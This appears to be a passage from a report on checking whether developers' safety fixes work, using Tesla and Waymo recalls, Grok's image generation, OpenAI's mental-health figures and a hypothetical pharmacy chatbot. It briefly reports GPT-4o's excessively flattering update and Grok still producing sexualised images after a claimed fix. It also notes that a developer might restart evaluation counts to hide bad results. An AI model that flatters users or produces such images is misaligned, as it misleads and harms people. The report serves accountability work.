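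Applying a reporting factor does not resolve the objections from independent researchers in Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026). One is that Waymo decides which data to release, although Waymo points to the crash and location data it publishes. Another is that about half of Waymo's California mileage is without passengers, so there is often nobody in the car to be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that comparing rates per mile is valid only if the roads, places and driving conditions also match.

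An evaluator checking a fix to a robotaxi can avoid most of this by comparing Waymo's crashes before and after the update, because that calculation uses neither the human rate nor the factor. Koopman makes a related proposal in Zipper's article, that companies "reset the odometer" for incident data after major updates. That would keep an old version's good record from hiding a new version's faults, but the old record should stay available as the baseline.

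### Several gaps at once

Real records usually have more than one gap, and the corrections for them are multiplied together. Suppose the regulator knows that unsafe replies in the log fell from 80 to 40, that use grew by between 20% and 50%, and that detection fell to no less than 60% of its earlier level. In the most favourable case, use grew by 50% and detection did not fall, so the new rate of unsafe replies is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 times the old one. In the least favourable case, use grew by 20% and detection fell to 60%, so the new rate is 0.5 / (1.2 × 0.6) = 0.69 times the old one. Allowing for chance variation in the counts widens the range to between about 0.23 and 1.01.

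The fix therefore almost certainly helped. The analysis shows no improvement only if every assumption takes its worst-case value and chance also favoured the developer. Reporting a single corrected figure, such as 0.48, would hide how much this conclusion depends on the regulator's judgement about detection.

An evaluator can test a correction for missing records before relying on it by hiding part of a complete set. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) does this for a method that estimates how many collisions with animals the police record as something else. It relabels 25%, 50% or 75% of the confirmed cases and checks whether the estimate matches the number hidden. The test shows only that the method can find cases hidden at random, but the failures missing from a developer's records are seldom missing at random.

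| Gap | Method | Assumption | Strongest claim it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing failures, detection measured | Divide each count by its detection probability | The planted failures resemble the real ones | "The fix cut failures by about 20%, but may have done nothing" |
| Missing failures, detection unknown | Tipping point | None about detection, but somebody must judge whether so large a fall is plausible | "The fix helped unless detection halved" |
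| Missing failures, two lists | Capture-recapture | The lists notice failures independently | "About 60 failures happened, and probably more" |
| Withheld cases | Bounds | None about the withheld cases | "The failure rate in the sample is between 0.8% and 20.8%" |
| Withheld cases, some opened | Random sample of the withheld cases | The evaluator controls the draw | "The failure rate in the sample is at most 1.8%, with 95% confidence" |
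| Imperfect detector | Correct for sensitivity and specificity, or read a sample of flags | Error rates are known, or sensitivity stayed the same | "Failures fell by about half, although flags fell by a third" |
| Missing exposure | Proxy | The proxy grows in step with real exposure | "Failures per user fell by 60%" |
| Missing exposure | Compare with a failure the fix should not affect | Nothing else changed the rate of that failure | "Unsafe doses fell by 58% relative to wrong opening hours" |
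| Unreported human crashes | Scale up the human count, or filter the robotaxi count | The factor fits the city, or the filter matches what people report | "Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, by a margin that depends on the method" |

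## Testing a fix without the developer's records

When a developer shares no records, outsiders can test the product, sample what it posts in public, study the developer's announcements and collect reports from users. This evidence is much better at showing that a fix failed than that it worked. If the updated pharmacy chatbot recommends even one unsafe dose, the problem isn't gone, but a month without a known case proves little because nobody may have been looking.

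The table shows what each source can do, on its own, for the four claims that "we have fixed it" may contain.

| Source | The fix is installed | The fixed system passes a test | Failures became rarer in use | The fix caused the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' own tests | Confirm or refute, for the copies tested | Confirm or refute | Cast doubt, if old and new versions behave alike | Only if the old version still runs somewhere |
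| Recall completion figures | Confirm on the manufacturer's word | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Samples of public output | Cast doubt | Neither | Confirm or refute, for public output only | Only with a comparison group |
| The developer's published figures | Confirm on the developer's word | Confirm on the developer's word | Confirm on the developer's word | Rarely |
| Users' reports with transcripts | Refute, if the old version is still answering | Neither | Neither, without usage figures | Neither |
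| Public incident databases | Show that the developer announced something | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Outside recordings such as Austin's school bus videos can do more, but few AI systems operate in front of somebody else's cameras.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from the one ahead, but the driver has to keep watching the road. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), driver misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and sent them a software update meant to make misuse harder. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the update's five parts. A tester with a car can check something about each of them:

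| Part of the update | What a tester can check | What only Tesla knows |
|---|---|---|
| Optional single-pull activation; an accidental tug on the wheel then switches off cruise control as well as steering | Whether the setting works and is on by default | How many drivers use it |
| Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway | When warnings appear | How often drivers use Autopilot there |
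| Closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on | When the first warning appears | How many drivers still look away |
| One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns | Whether the suspension happens | How many drivers it has affected |
| Larger warning text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y) | Size and position | Whether drivers react sooner |

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024, less than five months after the recall. Its research centre had compared the old and new software with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. This is a sensible test because a driver who wants to look at a phone can also cover the camera. The result was preliminary, and it doesn't show whether warnings came earlier when the camera could see the driver, or whether the larger text and the suspensions made drivers more careful.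 Krisher (2024), in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, reports Koopman's view that the recall did little to solve Autopilot's problems. The test supports that view only on the timing of warnings when the camera is covered.

The comparison was possible because NHTSA could still test the old software. Once an update has reached every customer, outsiders usually can't test the old version, so they need to have done so beforehand. A poison control centre that asked the pharmacy chatbot the same 200 questions every month would have a baseline ready when the developer announced its fix.

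NHTSA also counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, mostly from the crash reports that companies must file:

- In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path.
- In six, the car lost its grip on a slippery road.
- In five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the steering while cruise control stayed on.

These crashes refute the claim that the problem was gone. They don't show whether it had become rarer, because NHTSA published no mileage with them. None of the update's five parts deals with slippery roads, so the six crashes on them suggest that the recall was too narrow. The last five crashes are the kind that single-pull activation should prevent. Either those drivers hadn't switched it on or it didn't work, and the public record doesn't show which. Tesla had left the setting off by default in cars already on the road, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver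 could change it while driving.

Tesla also changed the sensitivity of the monitoring after activation, so testers in January and April may have examined different fixes. It released separate updates, which it had not included in the recall, to address hydroplaning and collisions in high-speed turn lanes. If crashes had fallen that spring, outsiders could not have told which update caused the drop.

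In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for figures that would settle much of this. It wanted the mileage for every week since the recall, split into miles on Autopilot with the update, on Autopilot without it and without Autopilot, for each model and hardware version. This was a much better request than the one NHTSA sent Waymo 19 months later, which asked for a lifetime total of school bus encounters per car. NHTSA also asked Tesla whether it had predicted how much parts of the update would reduce crashes. However, Tesla asked for confidential treatment of its entire first response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

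Installation figures are public. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 cars as "remedied" at the end of March 2024, or 90% of those recalled, and 2,007,492 at the end of 2025, or 98.8%. These totals include cars that received the update, cars that needed none and cars returned to inventory. They don't measure whether drivers pay more attention.

Installation figures help to interpret later crashes. If a recalled car crashes in 2026, it very probably had the update, unless the few owners who never installed it crash unusually often. But the public also needs to know which system was on. NHTSA's query excludes Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, so a crash with FSD engaged is not evidence about the Autopilot update. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes crashes with either system engaged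 and points to the redactions in the federal records.

More than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. The newest document in the public file seems to be NHTSA (2024), which gave Tesla until 4 September 2024 to submit some attachments. In September 2026 a member of Congress asked whether the agency had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. NHTSA had described such a test in 2024, but the public still doesn't know how the agency interpreted the result.

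The same letter to the government cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. If the videos are genuine, Tesla's safeguards still let some drivers fall asleep. The number of videos can't show whether this is becoming more common, because it depends on how many people film and post them.

### Images that Grok posted in public

Outsiders can measure a deployed system's failures when its output is public, as Grok's was when users of X asked it to undress people in photographs. Without help from X, AI Forensics measured the fall in the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing. The first sample had 20,000 images, so its margin of error for that share was less than one percentage point.

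A bigger risk is that the images researchers can find differ from those Grok made. Suppose Grok posts 500 images of undressed people and 500 others in an hour, and X deletes 450 of the undressed ones before the researchers look. They find that 50 of the remaining 550 images, or 9%, show undressed people, although Grok is still undressing people as often as before. Deleting the images quickly reduces the harm, but it is a different fix from refusing to make them. Researchers can tell the two apart by collecting images within minutes of posting and checking later which have disappeared.

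On 14 January 2026 X said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying subscribers. It also promised to block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot itself with photographs of themselves and colleagues. They still got sexualised images in most attempts, even when they said the person had not consented. The public Grok account on X, by contrast, was producing fewer such images than before. The reporters chose their own requests, so their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users got such images, but it does show that Grok as a whole had not stopped making them.

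Researchers could also have used X's country-by-country blocks to test whether a block caused Grok to refuse requests, by sending identical requests in the same hour from a country with the block and from one without it. If Grok had refused only in the country with the block, the block would almost certainly have been the reason. The test would not have covered users who got around the block by disguising their location.

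The authorities mostly demanded that the images stop. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. The European Commission's order to preserve documents was more useful for checking the fix, provided officials later ask how many requests Grok received and how many it refused.

### Figures that only the developer can check

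A developer's own figures are often the only ones available, and some are estimates of what would have happened if a fix had already been in place. *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, in an investigation of nine crashes in fog and other poor visibility, Tesla told NHTSA that newer FSD software would have prevented three. It made no such claim about the other six. To check Tesla's claim, somebody would have to run the newer software on the sensor recordings from the three crashes, which outsiders don't have.

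In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that a model update had cut undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. That claim is about real use, so outsiders could not check it without OpenAI's records. They could check only a related claim, by writing their own difficult conversations and comparing the update with GPT-4o, as OpenAI's clinicians had done. In the ChatGPT app, however, OpenAI was re-routing sensitive conversations to safer models, so a tester who selected GPT-4o might not have reached it in those conversations. Testing through OpenAI's developer API would probably avoid the re-routing, but it would also leave out some of the app's other safeguards.

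Researchers could estimate how much an update reduced bad replies in real use if enough people shared their conversations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 10,000 volunteers, that would be about 15 people a week. If a fifth of them got a bad reply before the update, the researchers would see three bad replies a week. They would need about 27 from before the update to detect a 65% cut reliably, so they would have to collect conversations for nine weeks before the update and nine weeks after. If only one reply in 20 was bad, each period would last more than eight months. The volunteers would also have to join before the update, and people in a crisis may be the least willing to share what they write.

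Regular publication would be easier. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, argued in a New York Times essay that month that the public deserves more than the company's word. He wanted OpenAI to publish its mental health figures regularly, as some social media companies do with their moderation figures. If the series began before the fix, OpenAI would find it harder to choose a flattering baseline. Publishing the numbers of failures and conversations would help much more, but outsiders would still have to trust the counts.

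### Reports from users

Users sometimes notice a failure before the developer does. After OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, users posted so many examples online that the company withdrew it about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that flattery was unusually easy to catch because it seemed to affect everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Posts about a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a rarely used drug would not spread as widely.

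Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, in which people affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences to an administrator. The administrator combines the reports over time, looks for patterns and acts on them. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government agency. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects already works this way, and an unusually high number of reports of one side effect leads to further research. Dai and colleagues know of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

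The transcript is the most valuable part of a report for checking a fix. One genuine transcript showing the same kind of failure after the fix was installed is enough to refute the claim that it no longer happens. Regulators already act on small numbers of complaints. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into Ford Maverick pickups after five owners complained that their rear-view cameras still froze despite a software fix. Ford had reported related failures too, but the public version leaves out how many.

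The number of reports is much harder to interpret, because a fix can raise it. Customers learn from the announcement that the chatbot has given unsafe doses, and the developer may add a button for reporting them. If customers go from reporting 2% of unsafe replies to reporting 10%, the number of reports rises even if the fix halves the failures. Some new reports will also be about old conversations, so the administrator should sort reports by conversation date.

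Comparing groups of users is often more informative than comparing totals. Suppose that after the fix, reports about the chatbot fall from 36 to 24 among English speakers and rise from 4 to 16 among Spanish speakers, so the total stays at 40. If publicity and usage changed by the same proportion for both groups, the failure rate for Spanish speakers rose about sixfold relative to the rate for English speakers, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 20. The administrator could conclude this without knowing how many conversations either group had, but could not tell whether the fix reduced failures overall.

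Several of the posts about GPT-4o came from users who were trying to get a dangerous answer. Their reports show that the failure is still possible, but an evaluator should count them separately from reports by customers who simply asked a question.

### What public incident databases can support

Databases built from news stories reflect what journalists choose to cover. After a poisoning makes headlines, editors look for similar cases and victims know whom to call, so the number of recorded incidents can rise just as a fix starts to work. Some entries also concern how people used a system rather than a malfunction, such as one Dai and colleagues mention about police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software.

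*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 of an initial 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had brought 456 of these failures (95%) to light, and the companies' own monitoring had found only 24. Failures that companies find and resolve themselves rarely become public, so the remaining 5% doesn't measure what share of their failures companies notice. Mumtaz and colleagues accept this and describe their sample as publicly visible failures, not a complete census.

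Their most striking result calls for more caution than they show. They found evidence of the monitoring required by the EU's AI Act in 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves, but in only 5.3% of the others. However, they counted the way an incident was detected as one sign of monitoring, which created part of that gap. They found no such evidence in 77.1% of all the incidents, but this doesn't show that companies broke the law, because the incidents go back to 2020 and the EU adopted the act only in June 2024.

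Their most relevant figure for judging fixes is that 57.5% of the incidents led to some kind of recall, suspension or removal. They identified these from keywords in the reports, so the figure measures how often companies reportedly acted, not how often the action worked. An evaluator can use the database to find failures worth retesting and to look for repeats after a fix.

Legally required crash reports are more complete than news stories, but gaps in them can also mislead. In October 2025, NHTSA told Tesla that it was auditing the company because numerous reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*). Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners call their cars across a parking lot, is a more extreme case. When NHTSA began investigating it in January 2025, Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the federal reporting order, according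 to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*. By the end of the investigation, NHTSA had identified 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes.

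## Deciding whether to close the case

A regulator that sees the results before deciding how much improvement is enough may end up accepting whatever the developer has achieved. Before anyone knows the results, it should write down which failures count, how much they must decrease, how much use it will observe, how it will treat missing records, and what would reopen the case. GovAI recommends that developers follow up on their fixes, and terms like these specify what the follow-up has to show.

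### A one-page plan

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gave 60 unsafe replies in 300,000 conversations about doses from March to May, and six of the 60 recommended more than twice the maximum dose. The company installs its fix in June, and the chatbot now has 200,000 such conversations a month. Before 1 July, the company and the regulator sign this plan:

| Term | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Failure | The chatbot writes a reply that recommends more than the maximum dose on the label, even if a pharmacist stops it |
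| Severe failure | The reply recommends more than twice the maximum |
| Exposure | Conversations in which a customer asks about a dose, under the same rule in both periods |
| Baseline | 60 failures, 6 of them severe, in 300,000 conversations |
| Observation | 600,000 conversations from 1 July, or about three months |
| Counting | The same detector and settings as in spring; two clinicians confirm each flag without knowing its date; only failures flagged within 30 days count |
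| Detection | The evaluator plants 250 failures before the fix and 250 after it, and scales the later count up if detection fell |
| Limit until closure | A pharmacist approves every reply about a dose before the customer sees it |
| To close | At most 40 failures, at most 2 of them severe |
| Newest version | At least 150,000 of the conversations, with at most 15 failures |
| Missing records | After the fix, a flagged conversation that the company can't produce counts as a failure |
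| If the fix falls short | The limit stays, and the company must improve the fix |
| To reopen | In any month, 20 failures per 200,000 conversations or 3 severe ones; a serious injury; or signs that somebody altered the records |

If the fix did nothing, the chatbot would give about 120 unsafe replies in 600,000 conversations. A count of 40 or fewer means the fix very probably cut the failure rate by at least half, because 40 is the highest count at which the top of the 95% interval for the rate ratio is below 0.5.

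| What the fix really does | Expected failures | Chance of 40 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | Practically none |
| Removes half | 60 | 0.4% |
| Removes two thirds | 40 | 54% |
| Removes three quarters | 30 | 97% |

Even a good fix that removes two thirds of the failures has almost a 50% chance of missing the target. Observing 1.2 million conversations, and recalculating the limit to match, would raise its chance of passing to about 77%. The regulator should decide whether to observe that many in June, not after a disappointing count.

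Flagged conversations that the company can't produce count as failures. If the clinicians confirm 31 failures and the company can't produce another 6 flagged conversations, the total is 37 and the case can close. If it can't produce 12, the total is 43, and the case stays open unless the company finds at least three of the missing conversations and they turn out to be harmless.

### Two ways to be wrong

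If the regulator closes the case on a useless fix, customers face the old failure rate while everybody believes the problem is over. Keeping the limit in place after a successful fix also does harm. At a minute per reply, approving 200,000 replies a month takes about 20 full-time pharmacists, and some customers will stop waiting and guess their dose.

Suppose that guessing causes 0.25 injuries on average if the limit lasts another three months. A useless fix that nobody noticed for a year would lead to 480 unsafe replies. If one in 100 injures somebody, that is 4.8 injuries. Lifting the limit is then the safer choice only if the chance that the fix is useless is below 0.25 / 4.8, or about 5%. The more often an unsafe reply leads to injury, the surer the regulator has to be:

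| Unsafe replies that injure somebody | Injuries in a year if the fix is useless | Lift the limit if the chance of a useless fix is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 48 | 0.5% |

Continued monitoring lets a regulator lift limits earlier. If monthly counts would expose a useless fix within two months instead of a year, the 4.8 injuries fall to 0.8 and the threshold rises from 5% to 31%.

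How likely a passing fix is to be useless depends on both how often useless fixes pass the test and how many of the developer's fixes are useless. Suppose 2.5% of useless fixes pass and 80% of good ones do. If half of a developer's fixes are useless, about 3% of those that pass are useless. If nine in ten are useless, the figure is 22%. It is therefore reasonable to demand more evidence from a developer whose earlier fixes for the same problem failed.

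The separate limit for severe failures also has to allow for chance. With no improvement, the chatbot would be expected to give about 12 severe replies in the observation period, and it would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of staying within the limit of two. A fix that removed 90% of severe replies would meet the limit 88% of the time. The same fix would fail a limit of zero 70% of the time, and even a chatbot with no severe replies in 600,000 conversations could have a true rate of 1 in 200,000.

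### What NHTSA relied on

NHTSA's recent decisions on Tesla depended more on how little harm had occurred than on measured improvement. The agency closed its investigation of Smart Summon, the feature for calling a car across a parking lot, on 3 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), the evidence was 17 incidents from owners' complaints to the agency and 142 from Tesla's complaint data. Nobody was hurt, and almost all the crashes caused only minor damage.

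NHTSA wrote only that a fraction of 1% of "millions" of sessions had ended in an incident, without giving the exact number of sessions. If there were three million, 159 incidents would be about 0.005%, and a rate a hundred times higher would still be a fraction of 1%. Four of the six software updates Tesla sent out during the investigation improved the detection of blocked cameras, a problem NHTSA had linked to only two crashes. The agency gave no count of incidents before and after any update, so the closing document provides no evidence that the updates worked.

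Closing the case was still defensible because NHTSA needed only evidence of low severity, and that evidence is stronger than the evidence of low frequency. People often don't report a scraped bumper, so the incident count is probably too low, but NHTSA would probably have heard about an injured pedestrian.

The power-steering case has more evidence of an effective fix. A voltage surge could damage a circuit in 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars and make them hard to steer. When NHTSA stepped up its investigation in February 2024, it had found 2,388 complaints, 2,264 of them in Tesla's data, and one crash. Tesla began sending out a software update in October 2023 but didn't recall the cars until early 2025. In its *Revised Chronology of the Defect Determination for SB-25-00-004*, Tesla said the recall was not a response to the investigation.

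NHTSA closed the case on 25 June 2026 in view of the recall, according to The Straits Times' *US safety agency ends power steering probe into 376,000 Tesla EVs*. A Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026), adds that NHTSA found a clear fall in complaints after the update and would keep monitoring the remedy. Neither report gives figures for the fall. The agency had received 124 complaints directly from owners by February 2024, and NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 128. If both numbers cover the same kind of complaint, only about four more arrived in over two years.

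A fall in complaints is stronger evidence that the fix worked here than it would be for a chatbot, because the recall covers a fixed group of 376,241 cars whose use probably changed little. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) shows that 99.9% of them had the update by April 2026. But complaints may have fallen anyway if weak circuits tend to fail early in a car's life, and almost no cars without the update were left for comparison.

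Complaints also rise and fall with news coverage. Four days after closing the steering case, NHTSA ended a four-year investigation into Teslas that braked for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, compared with 314 complaints by the time the case opened in February 2022. Tesla had released two updates in early 2022. NHTSA noted that complaints had coincided with a recall, the opening of its investigation and media coverage, and it did not report how many miles the cars had driven. Drivers may also have got used to the braking and stopped complaining. NHTSA had identified no collisions and cited the low hazard when it closed the case.

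In a third Tesla investigation, a period without new incidents was good evidence that no other cars were affected. Two cars missing a bolt had lost their steering wheels, both within 400 miles of driving. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe of Tesla Model Y Vehicles Without Manufacturer Action* (2026) reports NHTSA's reasoning that any other affected car would probably have failed already. That reasoning doesn't apply to the pharmacy chatbot, which is as likely to give an unsafe dose in its hundredth week as in its first.

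NHTSA kept investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving in fog and other poor visibility after Tesla updated the software. The agency reviewed the updates, which Tesla had made after known crashes, then upgraded the case in March 2026 to cover about 3.2 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

When NHTSA closed the Smart Summon and braking cases, it reserved the right to act again "if warranted by future circumstances". This wording leaves NHTSA flexibility but gives Tesla and the public no figure at which the agency would act.

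### How medical recalls end

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more systematic procedure for medical devices, but it mainly checks whether the remedy reached the users. The recalling company contacts its customers to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. FindLaw's *§ 21.7.42 Recall strategy* sets out five levels of checking, which range from all customers to none and include 10% and 2%. The company chooses a level in advance as part of its recall strategy.

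The FDA can then contact some customers itself. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) recommends visits over telephone calls, especially for the most dangerous recalls. For corrections that take time, such as new software, it suggests using some checks to confirm that customers know about the correction and later ones to confirm that it is complete. According to the rule as quoted by FindLaw, the agency ends a recall when the company has made "all reasonable efforts" and it is reasonable to assume that the correction is proportionate to the hazard.

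Checking that hospitals received and followed a recall notice doesn't measure whether patients suffer fewer injuries. In 2022 the maker of a silicone breathing tube responded to reports of blocked airways by updating its instructions to hospitals. In July 2024, after 77 complaints since 2020, it told customers to stop using the tubes, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Every hospital could have received and followed the first notice, and the recall would have passed its checks while patients were still at risk. Continued reporting of failures could reveal the problem.

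The checks also need staff. The FDA told GAO that it often skips in-person checks and reviews of companies' status reports. Of the 1,408 recalls from 2020 to 2024 that the FDA had ended, 74% stayed open past its target of three months after the company finished its work. One industry group told GAO that a recall that stays open too long may lead patients to choose a less helpful treatment, which is the second of the two errors.

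Medical device makers have a separate duty to find out whether their corrections work. ISO 13485, an international quality standard, requires them to check that a corrective action doesn't make the device less safe and to review whether the action worked (*ISO 13485:2016 REFERENCE* reproduces the clause). The US adopted the standard through FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), and FDA inspections have followed it since 2 February 2026, according to *ISO 13485 Audit Findings* (Chen, 2026). GHTF (2010), an international guidance document, defines verification as confirmation through "objective evidence" that an action meets specified requirements. A company must therefore specify a requirement before it can verify a fix, but ISO 13485 lets it choose the measure and the size of the improvement. If the pharmacy chatbot were a medical device, its maker would have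 to review whether the June fix worked, but could decide that a 10% cut was enough.

### When records are missing or refused

Courts sometimes assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. The plan for the chatbot similarly counts a missing flagged conversation as a failure, because only the company can prevent such gaps and it would otherwise benefit from losing its worst conversations.

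Gaps in the records can have innocent causes, however. The FDA accepts in its manual that a company may be unable to check its own recall, for example because a shop has no list of customers who paid cash. A chatbot company may have to delete conversations at a user's request. The regulator can compare the share of flagged conversations that are missing with the share missing overall. If 2% are missing overall, deletion requests are a plausible reason for 2% of the flagged ones to be missing, but if 30% of the flagged ones are missing, the company has to explain why.

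Other people's records can also help. When a company's customer list looks wrong, the FDA's manual suggests comparing it with invoices and shipping records. Where no such records exist, the rule against the company should still let an honest company clear its name with other evidence.

Limits on use protect people while the answer is uncertain, and they give the company a reason to produce its records quickly. But if the gap in the records has an innocent explanation, customers lose service even though nobody did anything wrong. A complete ban also cuts off evidence, because the evaluator can't check whether the chatbot answers questions about doses safely if it doesn't answer them at all. Requiring a pharmacist to approve the replies avoids this, since the chatbot keeps writing replies that the evaluator can count. The limit should match the severity of the failure, and the regulator should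 say which records the company must produce to have it lifted.

Penalties, such as the daily fines in NHTSA's letter to Waymo, suit a company that refuses or stalls, because they make withholding records more expensive than showing a bad result. They are a poor response when a company has lost records in good faith, because a fine can't bring back deleted logs and may lead companies to keep fewer records. They can also be slow. NHTSA opened its audit of Tesla's late crash reports in August 2025, and it was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). The FDA has a more direct option, which is that it may visit a company that doesn't answer its requests.

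### Systems that change every few weeks

If the chatbot company releases a new version every three weeks or so, four versions will share the 600,000 conversations. Starting again with each one would mean never reaching a verdict. Ignoring the changes would credit the newest version with the record of older ones. The regulator can agree with the company in advance which changes matter:

| Change | What happens to the earlier evidence |
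|---|---|
| Layout, opening hours, prices | It carries over |
| Wording of the system prompt, filter settings | It carries over if the old and new versions do equally well on the same test questions |
| New underlying model, new source of dose information, or another fix for the same failure | The observation period starts again |
| New detector | It carries over if the company runs both detectors on the same conversations and reports both counts |

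A test alone isn't enough for the second row. Suppose the four versions give 4, 5, 6 and 22 unsafe replies in 150,000 conversations each. The total of 37 is under the limit of 40, but the newest version is failing at almost three quarters of the original rate, and customers will go on using it. The plan therefore sets a separate limit of 15 for the newest version. A version that had removed three quarters of the failures would meet this limit more than 99% of the time, while a version as bad as the original would meet it about 0.2% of the time.

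Evidence that a fix works carries over to later software more easily when the fix acts on one known cause. Tesla's steering update was meant to protect particular circuits, so the earlier record would still be relevant after later updates that left this protection alone. Evidence about the Smart Summon updates is harder to carry over, because in November 2025 Tesla changed how the cars detect objects, which could affect any kind of collision. NHTSA closed the case less than five months later without separating the incidents that happened after the change.

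A developer could exploit the rule by releasing a new model to restart the count whenever it looked bad. Most of that temptation disappears if the pharmacist's approval stays in place during a restart and the failures of abandoned versions stay on the record as evidence about the company's fixes. An urgent safety update should still go out immediately, even if the regulator loses two months of data.
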